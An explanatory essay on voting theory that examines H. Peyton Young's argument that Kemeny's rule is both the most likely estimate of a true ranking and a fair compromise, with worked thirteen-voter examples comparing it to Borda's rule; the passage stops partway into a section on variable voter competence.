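# Defending one voting rule as both an estimate of the truth and a fair compromise

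## Two purposes of a vote, and two voting rules

A voting rule is a procedure that turns the ballots of several people into one result for the group. Social choice theory studies such rules for committees and juries as well as elections. Judging one rule better than another requires some idea of what the vote is for. Sometimes the voters are trying to find something out, and a good rule tends to give the right answer. At other times they want different things, and a good rule settles the matter fairly. In papers published from the 1980s on, the game theorist H. Peyton Young argued that one rule, now named after the mathematician John Kemeny, serves both purposes. If Young is right, a group can use the rule without first deciding which kind of vote it is holding.

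### Judgements and preferences

Twelve jurors have to decide whether a defendant committed a crime. The answer doesn't depend on how they vote, so if they disagree, some of them are wrong. Each vote is imperfect evidence of what happened, and the natural test of a rule for combining the votes is how often the verdict matches the facts. A juror outvoted eleven to one has some reason to wonder whether she misread the trial evidence.

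Five friends choosing a restaurant are in a different position. Three want pizza and two want Thai food. The two who lose the vote have not made a mistake about dinner. If they complain, they will say the result is unfair because the group had pizza last week too, or because nobody asked how much they dislike pizza.

On the truth-tracking reading, ballots are fallible judgements about a correct answer, which the voting rule should estimate. On the preference-aggregation reading, ballots express what people want, and the rule should strike a fair compromise among them. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, called these positions "rationalist" and "relativist". His labels are a little misleading, since a person can believe in moral facts and still think that a vote about dinner is only about tastes.

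The truth-tracking reading also applies outside the courtroom, wherever people share an objective but disagree about the means, because there is a right answer even if nobody can look it up. Young gives the example of a central bank's board whose members all want the highest long-run growth but disagree about whether to raise or lower interest rates. Company directors are in the same situation when they all want the chief executive who will bring the most profit but disagree about who that is.

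This is also the older reading in the theory of voting. Jean-Jacques Rousseau stated it starkly in the chapter *Voting* of *The Social Contract* (1762; Standard Ebooks edition). He held that a popular assembly is asked whether a proposed law conforms to the general will, meaning the constant will of all the members of the state, rather than exactly whether the citizens approve of the law. Each citizen gives an opinion on that question, and the vote count determines the answer. So when the opposite opinion prevails, he wrote, "this proves neither more nor less than that I was mistaken". He added that this holds only if the majority still has the qualities of the general will, but he gave no argument in the chapter that majorities usually do.

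The Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician, supplied the kind of argument that was missing in a 1785 essay on probability and majority decisions. According to Young, he started from the premise that governments exist to make decisions in the best interest of society. If one of two proposals is better for society, and voters can misjudge which, then choosing a voting rule becomes a problem of finding the rule that has the highest probability of picking the better proposal.

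The preference-aggregation reading took its modern form in 1950, when the economist Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, described voting and the market as methods of "amalgamating the tastes of many individuals". He set aside the older view, arguing that anyone who thinks the ranking of two social states stays the same however people's values change must believe in a social good that exists independently of what individuals desire. Arrow traced that belief to Plato, remarked that people had used it to justify government by elites (though he granted that it need not lead there), and reported that it was meaningless to the modern temperament. This describes an intellectual mood more than it refutes the older view. The objection also doesn't apply to factual questions, such as whether a defendant before a jury is guilty or how interest rates affect growth, because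 their answers don't depend on any Platonic ideal.

Preferences, in Arrow's sense, include more than what a person wants for herself. He distinguished her tastes, which concern her own consumption, from her values, which also include her standards of equity, and he thought social choice should be based on the ordering by values. A voter who ranks tax policies by how much equality they would bring is therefore expressing a preference by Arrow's definition, even if she thinks of herself as making a judgement.

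### The two-option jury theorem

Condorcet's best-known result, the jury theorem, concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct regardless of how people vote. An odd number *n* of people vote, and the majority decides. The theorem makes two assumptions about the voters (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021). First, each voter has the same probability *p* of voting for the correct option, called the voter's competence, and *p* is greater than one half. Second, the voters are right or wrong independently of one another, so learning that one voted correctly does not change the probability that any other did. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is correct increases with *n* and approaches 1 as *n* grows without limit.

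Procaccia, Singh and de Raaij (2026) derive the limit from the law of large numbers in *The Epistemic Approach to Voting*, a set of Harvard lecture notes. The votes behave like tosses of a coin that lands on the truth with probability *p*. Over many tosses, the share of correct votes settles close to *p*, so if *p* exceeds one half, the majority is almost certainly correct. When *p* is 0.6, one voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three voters about 65 per cent, a majority of eleven about 75 per cent and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. When *p* is 0.4, the majority of a large group is almost certainly wrong.

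Young applies the idea to a jury of twelve, each with a competence of 0.6, who all vote to convict. He mistakenly puts the chance that the defendant is innocent at less than one in fifty thousand. His claim relies on 0.4¹², or about one in 60,000, which is the chance that twelve such jurors would all convict an innocent defendant. If guilt and innocence were equally likely before the trial, the chance that a unanimously convicted defendant is innocent would be about one in 130, because twelve correct votes are (0.6/0.4)¹² ≈ 130 times as probable as twelve mistaken ones.

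His larger point still holds after the correction. A court that convicts only when all twelve jurors agree will rarely convict the innocent, but it will also acquit nearly everyone who is guilty, since twelve jurors of modest competence hardly ever agree. Its overall chance of a correct verdict is about 0.501, barely better than a coin toss. Simple majority reaches about 0.665, even if every six–six split counts as a failure. Young adds that, for an odd number of equally competent and independent voters, no rule for two options is more likely to be right than simple majority. A court may still prefer unanimity because it thinks a false conviction is much worse than a false acquittal. So to choose a rule, even a group that seeks only the truth needs a loss function, which specifies how bad each possible error is, as well as the probabilities.

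Both of the theorem's assumptions are open to doubt, especially independence, because jurors hear the same witnesses and a convincing liar can mislead all of them at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore rejects the claim that large crowds are nearly infallible, but defends the more modest claim that larger groups tend to do better. Both assumptions also presuppose that one option is correct by a standard outside the vote, and no improvement in the mathematics can remove that requirement. The number *p* has no meaning for the five friends because their vote has no correct answer for them to find.

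### Thirteen voters and three options

With three or more options, a vote for a single favourite doesn't show how a voter compares the others, so theorists usually let each voter submit a ranking. The full list of the voters' rankings is called the profile. The vote matrix is a table, calculated from the profile, that shows for each pair of options how many voters rank the first above the second. A ranking rule turns a profile into a collective ranking of all the options, or several rankings if there is a tie. A choice rule gives only a winner. A club electing one treasurer needs only a choice rule, but a committee that has to order grant proposals before it knows its budget needs a ranking rule.

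If the purpose of a vote is to track the truth, the vote must now estimate a true ranking. This requires a noise model, which gives the probability of each ballot given the correct answer. The jury theorem's two assumptions form a very simple noise model. In the version for several options that goes back to Condorcet, as Procaccia and colleagues define it, each voter compares every pair of options separately and gets each comparison right with the same probability *p*, which is greater than one half and independent of all the other comparisons. Competence is then the probability that a voter orders a pair of options correctly.

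*Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (Young, 1988) uses an example in which two voting rules give different results. Thirteen voters rank three options, *a*, *b* and *c*. Six rank *a* first, *b* second and *c* third, written *abc*. Five have the ranking *bca* and two have *cab*. Arrow had used the same three rankings in an example with three voters choosing between disarmament, cold war and hot war. Here the options could be restaurants, or they could be three policies from another of Young's examples (more police, longer prison sentences, training for ex-convicts), which the voters rank by how much each would reduce crime per dollar. The vote matrix is the same in either case. Each row shows the votes that an option receives against each of the others.

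| | over *a* | over *b* | over *c* | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | – | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| *b* | 5 | – | 11 | 16 |
| *c* | 7 | 2 | – | 9 |

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option by a simple majority. This profile has none. Option *a* beats *b* by 8 to 5, *b* beats *c* by 11 to 2, and *c* beats *a* by 7 to 6, so the majorities form a cycle. The cycle may look like error or like real conflict, depending on how one reads the ballots. Any ranking the group adopts will go against at least one majority.

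Kemeny's rule selects the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes. Young calls the number of pairwise votes that agree with a ranking its support. The support for *abc* is 25, the sum of the 8 votes for *a* over *b*, the 11 for *b* over *c* and the 6 for *a* over *c*. There are only six possible rankings, so one can check them all.

| Ranking | Pairwise votes that agree | Support | Total distance |
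|---|---|---|---|
| *abc* | 8 + 11 + 6 | 25 | 14 |
| *bca* | 11 + 7 + 5 | 23 | 16 |
| *bac* | 5 + 11 + 6 | 22 | 17 |
| *cab* | 7 + 8 + 2 | 17 | 22 |
| *acb* | 6 + 2 + 8 | 16 | 23 |
| *cba* | 2 + 5 + 7 | 14 | 25 |

The last column uses Kemeny's 1959 formulation, which measures the distance between two rankings by the number of pairs they order differently. We can then look for the ranking with the smallest total distance to the ballots. Thirteen ballots with three pairs each contain 39 pairwise votes. Each vote either agrees with a given ranking or adds to its distance, so the ranking with the most support also has the smallest total distance. That ranking is *abc*. With three options, we can also find it by dropping the narrowest majority in the cycle, here the 7 to 6 for *c* over *a*, and reading the ranking off the other two. Procaccia and colleagues apply this shortcut to the same matrix.

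Jean-Charles de Borda, Condorcet's colleague and rival at the French Academy of Sciences, had presented a different rule there in 1770. On each ballot, Borda's rule gives an option one point for each option below it, and it then ranks the options by total points. Option *b* earns one point from each of the six *abc* voters, two from each of the five *bca* voters and none from the two *cab* voters, for a score of 16. Option *a* scores 14 and *c* scores 9, so Borda's ranking is *bac*.

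These scores are the row sums of the vote matrix, since each point an option earns is one voter's preference for it over another option. The two rules therefore use the same numbers in different ways. Eight of the thirteen voters place *a* above *b*, and so does Kemeny's ranking. Borda's rule puts *b* ahead because *b* gets 11 votes against *c* while *a* gets only 6, and that advantage of five outweighs *a*'s advantage of three in the direct contest. Borda's order contradicts two of the three majorities, and no voter submitted it. However, *b* is last on only two ballots and *a* is last on five, so a group of friends might reasonably think *b* the safer place to eat.

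We cannot decide which result is better by arithmetic alone. We also need either a view of what the thirteen voters were doing or an argument that holds whatever they were doing. Young made the second kind of argument for Kemeny's rule, defending it both as an estimate of a true ranking and as a compromise between conflicting opinions. A committee that accepted both defences could adopt *abc* even if half its members believed they were judging crime policies on the evidence and the other half believed they were bargaining over values. This raises the question of whether it matters which view of the vote is right when a rule can be defended under both.

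## Young's two arguments for Kemeny's rule

To defend Kemeny's rule as an estimate of the truth, Young starts from a noise model and uses only elementary probability. His defence of the rule as a compromise has two versions. In one, he measures how far each possible ranking is from the ballots. In the other, he lists requirements for a fair rule and proves that only Kemeny's rule meets them all.

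### The most likely ranking

Suppose the thirteen voters are ranking the crime policies, and one of the six possible rankings is correct. Under Condorcet's noise model, every pairwise comparison is right with the same probability *p*, independently of the rest. If the correct ranking is *abc*, the 25 pairwise votes that agree with it are right and the other 14 are wrong. Because the comparisons are independent, the probability of these votes is the product of their individual probabilities, *p*²⁵(1 − *p*)¹⁴.

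If the correct ranking were *bca*, 23 of the votes would be correct and 16 would be mistakes, so the votes would have probability *p*²³(1 − *p*)¹⁶. Dividing the probability under *abc* by the probability under *bca* gives (*p*/(1 − *p*))², which is greater than 1 for any *p* above one half. When *p* is 0.6, the votes are 2.25 times as probable under *abc* as under *bca*.

With *n* voters and *m* options, there are *M* = *nm*(*m* − 1)/2 pairwise votes. In Young's general formula, if a ranking with support *s* is correct, the probability of the votes is proportional to *p*ˢ(1 − *p*)ᴹ⁻ˢ. Each extra vote that agrees with the ranking multiplies this probability by *p*/(1 − *p*), so the ranking with the greatest support is always the maximum-likelihood estimate, the one that would make the observed ballots most probable. Kemeny's rule chooses that ranking.

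This derivation has a small gap. A voter who judged each pair separately might place *a* above *b*, *b* above *c* and *c* above *a*, which is not a ranking and can't go on a ballot. With three options and a *p* of 0.6, this would happen 24 per cent of the time. We can fix the model by supposing that such a voter starts again until her judgements form a ranking. This multiplies the probability of every possible ballot by the same factor, whichever ranking is correct, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

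The value of *p* doesn't affect which ranking comes first, so a group can use the rule without knowing how competent its members are, provided they are equally competent and better than chance. But it does affect how confident the group should be in the result. If all six rankings were equally likely before the vote, *abc* has a 55 per cent chance of being entirely correct when *p* is 0.6, and nearly a 99 per cent chance when *p* is 0.9. When *p* is 0.51, the chance is only about one in five, not much better than the one in six it had before the vote.

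With two options, the same reasoning leads to simple majority rule. In Young's example, a hundred voters with a competence of 0.6 split 55 to 45, which is about 58 times as probable if the majority is right as it is if the minority is right. Condorcet also had the answer for three options, which he illustrated with sixty voters whose majorities form a cycle. Option *a* beats *b* by 6 votes, *b* beats *c* by 24, and *c* beats *a* by 10. Dropping the narrowest majority, *a* over *b*, leaves the ranking *bca*, which has a support of 104 against 100 for *abc*. For four or more options, however, Condorcet seems to have become confused, and Young says he did not get the correct answer. The general rule is Young's completion of Condorcet's argument.

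### The ranking closest to the ballots

If the thirteen voters are instead ranking restaurants, none of the six rankings is correct, so the ballots can't be evidence of a correct one. For this case, Young turns to Kemeny's 1959 paper, in which Kemeny treated the ballots as data and looked for the ranking that best averages them. The average depends on Kemeny's distance, the number of pairs that two rankings order differently. The distance between *abc* and *bac* is 1, because they differ only in the order of *a* and *b*, and the distance between *abc* and *cba* is 3.

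Kemeny derived this distance from a set of more basic conditions. Can and Storcken (2013), in *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance*, show that four are enough, since a fifth condition on his list follows from the others:

- The measure behaves like a distance. For example, it is the same in both directions, and no detour is shorter than the direct route.
- If one ranking lies between two others, meaning that it agrees with both of them wherever they agree with each other, then the two shorter distances add up to the longer one. Kemeny called this condition betweenness.
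- Renaming the options changes no distance.
- The smallest possible distance between two different rankings is 1, which only fixes the unit. (Kemeny allowed ties within a ranking, so on his scale swapping two neighbours counts as 2. This doubles every distance and affects no comparison.)

These conditions imply that a disagreement about which option is best counts exactly as much as a disagreement about which is worst. Suppose that swapping the top two of three options covers a distance *t*, and swapping the bottom two covers a distance *u*. We can get from *xyz* to *zyx* by swapping the top pair, then the bottom pair, then the top pair again, which covers *t* + *u* + *t*. If we start with the bottom pair instead, we cover *u* + *t* + *u*. By betweenness, both sums equal the distance from *xyz* to *zyx*, so *t* = *u*. Someone who thinks that first place matters more has to reject one of the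 conditions, and betweenness is the natural one to reject.

Kemeny's ranking minimises the total distance to the ballots, so statisticians would call it their median. In the thirteen-voter profile, this ranking is *abc*, which matches six ballots exactly and disagrees with each of the other seven on two pairs, for a total distance of 14. Borda's ranking, *bac*, disagrees with eleven ballots on one pair each and with the two *cab* ballots on all three pairs, for a total of 17. The voters lose less in total under *abc*, but *bac* spreads the loss over all thirteen of them, and we need a further argument to show that the smaller total is fairer.

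Choosing a distance also doesn't establish that its total is the right thing to minimise. Kemeny considered minimising the sum of the squared distances, which gives a mean instead of a median, and left the choice open. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, preferred the median because it always ranks a Condorcet winner first. They also thought Kemeny should have applied his conditions to the voting rule instead of the distance, because the rule's properties are what matter to a group. They noted that Kemeny had posed his problem for a group of "experts", so the median has no essential connection with tastes, and Young's use of it for conflicts of values was his own interpretation.

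### Five requirements for a fair rule

The other version of the compromise argument is based on what people who disagree could reasonably demand of a rule before they know how the vote will turn out, and it doesn't use a distance. Young lists five requirements for a ranking rule and states that only Kemeny's rule satisfies them all.

Anonymity means that the collective ranking stays the same if two voters exchange ballots, so no voter has more influence because of who she is.

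Neutrality means that the result does not depend on the names of the options. If a club keeps its present rules unless two thirds of the members vote to change them, its procedure is not neutral, because it favours the status quo. There may be good reasons for this, but members who want change can fairly say that the procedure isn't impartial between the options.

Unanimity, which economists call the Pareto condition, requires the collective ranking to place one option above another whenever every voter does. A collective ranking that reversed an order everyone agreed on would make every voter worse off.

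Reinforcement requires that if two groups separately reach the same ranking, the two groups together reach it too. Young's example is a legislature in which the House of Representatives and the Senate both order three proposals *abc*. A joint vote with the same ballots should also give *abc*. If a rule produces ties, the combined group must choose exactly the rankings that both groups chose, provided that there is at least one. Young and Levenglick compare reinforcement to unanimity among subgroups, and find it hard to see how a rule without it could gain general acceptance. A rule that violated it would make the outcome depend on whether a chairman counted the ballots in one batch or two, even when both batches agreed.

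The last requirement, local independence, is a weaker form of Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that the collective order of some options should depend only on how the voters order those options. Young gives two practical reasons to want Arrow's condition. It stops people from manipulating a vote by putting extra options on the ballot, and it lets voters decide among the options in front of them without having to consider every other option that somebody might have proposed. However, Arrow's theorem shows that no reasonable rule for three or more options can fully satisfy the condition.

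Young therefore requires only local independence, under which options that stand next to one another in the collective ranking keep their order when the other options are removed. This applies to any unbroken run of options, so removing the top or bottom half of a ranking can't change the order of the other half. Kemeny's rule, which chooses the ranking with the most total support, meets this requirement. Rearranging the options within a run doesn't change how many votes the ranking gets from pairs with one option inside the run and one outside. If another order within the run had more support when those options were considered alone, putting it into the full ranking would increase the total, so Kemeny's rule would not have chosen the original ranking.

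### Three weak options on the ballot

Young illustrates local independence with a hundred voters and six options, of which three (*a*, *b* and *c*) are serious proposals. The vote matrix for these three alone is as follows.

| | over *a* | over *b* | over *c* | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | – | 51 | 54 | 105 |
| *b* | 49 | – | 68 | 117 |
| *c* | 46 | 32 | – | 78 |

Borda's rule ranks them *bac*. Political strategists then add three more options, *d*, *e* and *f*, each of which loses to each of the original three by a majority. Although no voter changes her mind about *a*, *b* or *c*, Borda's rule now ranks the six options *cabdef*, reversing the order of the serious proposals. This happens because an option also earns points from its contests with the new options. Option *a* gets 180 votes in those contests, for a total score of 285. Since *c* finishes ahead of *a*, it must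 have won more than 207 of the 300 votes in its contests with the new options, and *b* must have won fewer than 168. The strategists could therefore make *c* win by nominating options that *c* beats by larger margins than *a* and *b* do.

Kemeny's rule gives *abc* before the newcomers arrive and *abcdfe* afterwards. We can find this without checking all 720 rankings. Option *a* beats every other option, and Kemeny's rule always ranks a Condorcet winner first. If it didn't, the Condorcet winner would be immediately below some option it beats, and swapping the two would increase the ranking's support. With *a* in first place, the same reasoning puts *b* second and *c* third. Local independence then lets us order *d*, *e* and *f* as if they were the only options.

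In Young's terms, this protection means nobody can manipulate the rule "from below" with inferior options or "from above" with utopian ones, which are attractive but infeasible. However, an option that ends up in the middle of the ranking can still change the order of the others. In the thirteen-voter profile, Kemeny's ranking is *abc*, but removing *b* puts *c* ahead of *a*, because *c* beats *a* by 7 to 6. Local independence doesn't apply to *a* and *c*, since *b* is ranked between them. People who favour *a* over *c* therefore have a reason to keep *b* on the ballot.

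### Why only Kemeny's rule meets the requirements

Young took the uniqueness result from his earlier work with Levenglick, published as a research report in 1977 and in a journal in 1978. The original theorem uses neutrality, reinforcement and what they called the Condorcet property. Zwicker (2004), in *Note on an Extension of a Theorem of Saari and Merlin*, defines this property in two parts. If a majority prefers *x* to *y*, the collective ranking never places *y* immediately above *x*. If the voters are evenly split between *x* and *y*, and the two are neighbours in a winning ranking, swapping them gives another winning ranking.

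This property follows from Young's five requirements. Suppose that in a vote between two options, eight voters prefer *a* to *b* and five prefer *b* to *a*. We can split them into one group with five voters from each side and another with the remaining three. The evenly divided group must produce a tie, because swapping the names of the options leaves the same set of ballots, and anonymity and neutrality forbid the rule from treating the two options differently. The other three voters all prefer *a*, so by unanimity their result is *a* above *b*. That is the only ranking that both groups chose, so by reinforcement it is the result for all thirteen. The argument works for any majority, so a rule satisfying the first four requirements must use simple majority rule for two options. Local independence extends this to votes with more options, because neighbours in a collective ranking must stand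 in the order they would have if they were the only two options.

It remains to show that the Condorcet property, neutrality and reinforcement together leave only Kemeny's rule. The thirteen-voter profile shows how this works with three options. We can form a committee from three of its voters, one with each of the ballots *abc*, *bca* and *cab*. Their majorities form a cycle in which each option beats the next by two votes to one. The Condorcet property eliminates *acb*, *bac* and *cba*, since each places some option immediately above one that beats it. If we rename *a* as *b*, *b* as *c* and *c* as *a*, the committee has the same three ballots as before, so by neutrality the other three rankings must tie.

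Ten voters remain, five with the ballot *abc*, four with *bca* and one with *cab*. Among them *a* beats *b* by 6 to 4, *b* beats *c* by 9 to 1, and *a* and *c* tie at 5 to 5. The Condorcet property again eliminates *acb*, *bac* and *cba*. It now eliminates *bca* too, because *c* and *a* are tied neighbours in that ranking, so if *bca* were a winner, *bac* would have to be one as well, and *bac* is already excluded. *cab* fails for the same reason, since swapping *c* and *a* gives *acb*. This leaves only *abc*, which is also one of the three rankings that tied in the small committee. By reinforcement, *abc* is therefore the sole result for all thirteen voters, which is Kemeny's ranking, obtained here without counting support or measuring a distance.

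For more than three options, Young and Levenglick use geometry. They first show that the result can depend only on the majority margins, because adding a balanced group of voters, for whom all rankings tie, never changes the outcome. Each set of margins is then a point in a space with one dimension for each pair of options. When two groups merge, their margins add up, so reinforcement implies that the points at which the rule selects a given ranking form a convex region, one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Flat boundaries separate the regions of different rankings. The results for smaller numbers of options imply that the boundary between two neighbouring regions lies where the two rankings have equal support. A ranking that has at least as much support as all its neighbours has the greatest support overall, so the rule can select only Kemeny rankings.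 Finally, they show that when several Kemeny rankings tie, the rule selects all of them.

Young and Levenglick proved a stronger result. They replaced the Condorcet property with a weaker one, which requires only that an option that ties with every other option may stand anywhere in the ranking. Three neutral and reinforcing rules satisfy this condition: Kemeny's rule, the rule that turns Kemeny's ranking upside down, and the rule that declares a tie between all rankings however people vote. Unanimity excludes the last two.

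Borda's rule satisfies every requirement except local independence. It ranks the options *bac* for the thirteen voters, with *b* immediately above *a*, although *a* would beat *b* by 8 to 5 if *c* were not on the ballot. A defender of Borda's rule can accept the theorem and reply that the contests with *c* are relevant because they show how well each option does in general. The theorem shows only that anyone who accepts the five requirements must accept Kemeny's rule, so the requirements themselves need a separate argument.

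The theorem also applies only to complete rankings, not to winners. Suppose one committee has twice as many voters of each kind as our profile, so it has 12 *abc*, 10 *bca* and 4 *cab*. A second committee has 10 *acb* and 9 *cab*. Kemeny's rule gives *abc* in the first and *acb* in the second, so both committees put *a* first. But if they vote together, *c* beats both *a* and *b* by 23 to 22, and Kemeny's rule puts *c* first. This doesn't violate reinforcement, because the committees reached different rankings, though their members might well find it strange. Other rules have the same defect, since Young and Levenglick prove that with three or more options, no choice rule that always elects a Condorcet winner can satisfy reinforcement for winners.

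### Why Young thought the question could stay open

Young concluded in his 1988 paper that, if we use this rule, we "need not resolve the question" of which kind of vote we are holding. We can set out his reasoning as an argument by cases:

1. The ballots in a vote are judgements about a correct ranking, preferences, or a mixture of the two.
2. If they are judgements, Kemeny's rule gives the best estimate of the correct ranking.
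3. If they are preferences, Kemeny's rule gives the best compromise.
4. If they are a mixture, this raises no problem that the other two cases don't already raise.
5. Therefore Kemeny's rule is the best rule in every case, and a group can use it without deciding which case it is in.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Similarly, a doctor who knows that a patient has one or both of two infections, and that the same drug is the best treatment in each case, can prescribe it without waiting for a test. The likelihood derivation supports premise 2, and the median and the uniqueness theorem support premise 3. Young gives much less support to premise 4. In *Optimal Group Decisions* he discusses votes about facts and votes about values separately, and he doesn't work through a vote that involves both, though many real votes do. For example, people who disagree about prison sentences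 usually disagree both about what reduces crime and about how much punishment is just.

Young qualified his conclusion. He wrote that the two approaches yield the same method "under suitable conditions", and conceded that it may be too optimistic to assume that every voter is more likely to be right than wrong. He accepted that one can quibble with how realistic his independence assumptions are, though he thought they merely simplified the calculations. In the 1988 paper he also accepted that Borda's rule can be the better estimate when a group wants only the single best option. As for compromise, he claimed that the median was the most appropriate solution "in a statistical sense", a weaker claim than calling it the fairest. Local independence also doesn't prevent voters from misreporting their rankings to get a better result, since almost no voting rule is immune to that.

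Young also conceded that Kemeny's rule is harder to calculate than Borda's, though he called the calculation nearly trivial for six or fewer options. In 1994 he predicted that the rule would become a standard tool for group decisions. But the number of possible rankings grows from 720 with six options to more than 3.6 million with ten, so votes with more options need shortcuts like the one that worked for the hundred voters.

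Young also concedes that if some voters are known to have better judgement than others, the best estimate gives their votes more weight. This is sensible for a central bank's board that wants an accurate forecast, but it violates anonymity, one of the five requirements that support premise 3. Premises 2 and 3 of the argument by cases therefore recommend different rules when some voters are known to have better judgement.

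## Why the two arguments reach the same rule

Young's two defences of Kemeny's rule both rely on counting the pairs on which a ranking disagrees with the ballots. In the likelihood argument, each disagreement is a voter's mistake, and in the distance argument, it is a pair on which the group overrules a voter. Writing Condorcet's noise model in terms of distance shows why the most likely ranking is also the closest to the ballots.

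### From distance to probability

A ballot that disagrees with the correct ranking on *d* pairs contains *d* mistakes. Under Condorcet's model, each mistake multiplies the ballot's probability by *q* = (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is less than 1 when *p* is above one half. The ballot's probability is therefore *c*·*q*ᵈ, where the constant *c* makes the probabilities of all possible ballots add up to 1. For example, when *p* is 0.6, *q* is two thirds. If the correct ranking is *abc*, a voter submits *abc* with probability 28 per cent, *acb* or *bac* with 19 per cent each, *bca* or *cab* with 13 per cent each, and *cba* with 8 per cent.

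Since the voters are independent, we multiply these probabilities to get the probability of the whole profile. With *n* voters and a total distance of *D*, that probability is *c*ⁿ*q*ᴰ, and its logarithm is *n* log *c* + *D* log *q*. The logarithm turns the product over ballots into a sum, and total distance is also a sum over ballots. Because log *q* is negative, the ranking with the smallest total distance has the highest likelihood. For the thirteen voters, that ranking is again *abc*.

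This calculation would also work for other distances, as *Good Rationalizations of Voting Rules* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2010) explains. If a distance between rankings doesn't depend on the names of the options, and a ballot's probability falls exponentially with its distance from the correct ranking, then the most likely ranking is the one with the smallest total distance to the ballots.

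The link requires *c* to be the same whichever answer is correct. This holds for rankings, because we can turn any ranking into any other by renaming the options. Pivato (2011), in *Voting rules as statistical estimators*, gives a case where it doesn't hold. When people estimate a number on a fixed scale, their errors can fall on either side of a true value in the middle, but on only one side of a true value at the end. The number with the smallest total distance to their estimates is then no longer the maximum-likelihood estimate. With many voters, choosing that number amounts to assuming in advance that the truth almost certainly lies near the centre of the scale.

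Pivato also shows that the noise model determines which function of the distance to add up. If a ballot's probability falls with the square of its distance, the best estimate is the mean, which minimises the sum of squared distances. Kemeny considered the mean as an alternative to the median and left the choice open. If the goal is to estimate the truth, that choice depends on a factual question, how rare large errors are. For the thirteen voters, the mean is also *abc*, with a sum of squares of 28 against 29 for *bac*.

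We can also start from a noise model and treat the negative logarithm of a ballot's probability as that ballot's penalty. Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia prove in *Preference Functions That Score Rankings and Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that a neutral ranking rule is a maximum-likelihood estimator exactly when it works by adding up penalties of this kind over the ballots. However, the penalties need not form a distance. The penalty from one ranking to another may differ from the penalty in the reverse direction, or exceed the total penalty of going through a third ranking.

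With Kemeny's rule, the same function serves as both cost and distance. Elkind and colleagues looked for this property in three other rules and didn't find it:

- Plurality, which counts only first places, is an estimator and also minimises a total distance, but no single function can do both jobs.
- Borda's rule is an estimator, but its costs are not a distance. It does have a compromise interpretation, in which we count the swaps of neighbouring options that would bring a given option to the top of every ballot. For the thirteen voters this takes 10 swaps for *b*, 12 for *a* and 17 for *c*, which gives Borda's order, *bac*. The consensus here is agreement on a winner, whereas Kemeny's rule looks for agreement on a whole ranking.
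- Single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and ranks the options in reverse order of elimination, failed even weaker versions of the test.

### Fairness requirements and their statistical counterparts

Young's other argument for the compromise used five requirements and no distance, but it also resembles the likelihood argument, because each requirement corresponds to an assumption about how voters make mistakes. Some of these correspondences are theorems, and one is only a parallel.

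| Requirement | Statistical assumption | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | All voters are equally competent | Theorem in both directions, for rules that are estimators |
| Neutrality | Errors are symmetric between options, and no earlier evidence favours any ranking | Theorem in both directions for the errors, if the rule is an estimator |
| Unanimity | *p* is greater than one half | Direct calculation in Condorcet's model |
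| Reinforcement | Voters err independently of one another | Theorem in one direction |
| Local independence | *p* is the same for every pair | Parallel |

Pivato proves that an estimator is anonymous exactly when some noise model that treats all voters alike produces it. A group can adopt an anonymous rule even if its members are not equally competent. The theorem establishes only what would have to be true of the members for the rule to give the best estimate.

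For neutrality, Conitzer and colleagues show that if a neutral rule is an estimator for any noise model, it is also an estimator for one that treats the options symmetrically. We can construct the symmetric model by averaging the rule's scores over every renaming of the options. The other half of the assumption concerns what the group knew before the vote. If a reliable earlier study favoured longer prison sentences, the most probable ranking would have to reflect it. The result would then depend on which policy was which, so the rule would not be neutral.

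Unanimity corresponds to the assumption that voters do better than chance. If *p* were below one half, the most likely ranking would be the one with the least support, which is Kemeny's ranking reversed. If *p* were exactly one half, the ballots would contain no information and all rankings would tie. Kemeny's rule, its reverse and the rule that ties all rankings are the same three that remained in Young and Levenglick's stronger theorem before unanimity excluded the last two.

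*Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2005) connects independence to reinforcement. If *abc* is the ranking that makes the House's ballots most probable, and also the Senate's, it gives the largest product of the two probabilities. When the voters are independent, that product is the probability of all the ballots together, so *abc* is the best estimate for the joint vote. The converse fails for single transferable vote, which satisfies reinforcement for rankings even though, as Conitzer and colleagues show, no noise model produces it for groups of every size. A model can imitate the rule up to a fixed number of voters by making some mistakes so much rarer than others that no group of that size could outweigh them.

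Kemeny's rule satisfies local independence because it counts a pairwise vote the same wherever the two options stand in the ranking, and a constant *p* justifies this equal counting. Pivato points out that, by Young and Levenglick's theorem, Kemeny's rule is the only anonymous and neutral estimator that satisfies unanimity and local independence. But the theorem uses all these requirements together to identify the rule, so it doesn't prove that local independence alone is equivalent to a constant *p*.

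Lederer (2024), in *Bivariate Scoring Rules*, comes closer to isolating the condition that makes the votes count equally. He studies a class of rules, including Kemeny's and Borda's, that can weight a pairwise vote by where the two options stand on the ballot. Every rule in the class satisfies reinforcement and a version of local independence in which the ballots still show unavailable options. Lederer singles out Kemeny's rule by also requiring that unavailable options not affect the result. This requirement is parallel to a constant *p* but not equivalent to it, because his weights depend on positions on the ballot, while a varying *p* would depend on positions in the true ranking.

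### When some pairs are easier to judge

Voters usually find it easier to put a very good option above a very bad one than to order two options of similar quality. Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon (2004), in *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities*, therefore let *p* increase with the number of places between two options in the true ranking. They keep the rest of Condorcet's model, so their work tests the effect of holding *p* constant.

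| | over *a* | over *b* | over *c* | over *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | – | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *b* | 4 | – | 5 | 7 |
| *c* | 4 | 4 | – | 6 |
| *d* | 4 | 2 | 3 | – |

Option *a* beats every other option by 5 to 4. The majorities form no cycle and give the ranking *abcd*, which Kemeny's rule chooses with a support of 33, against 32 for *bacd*.

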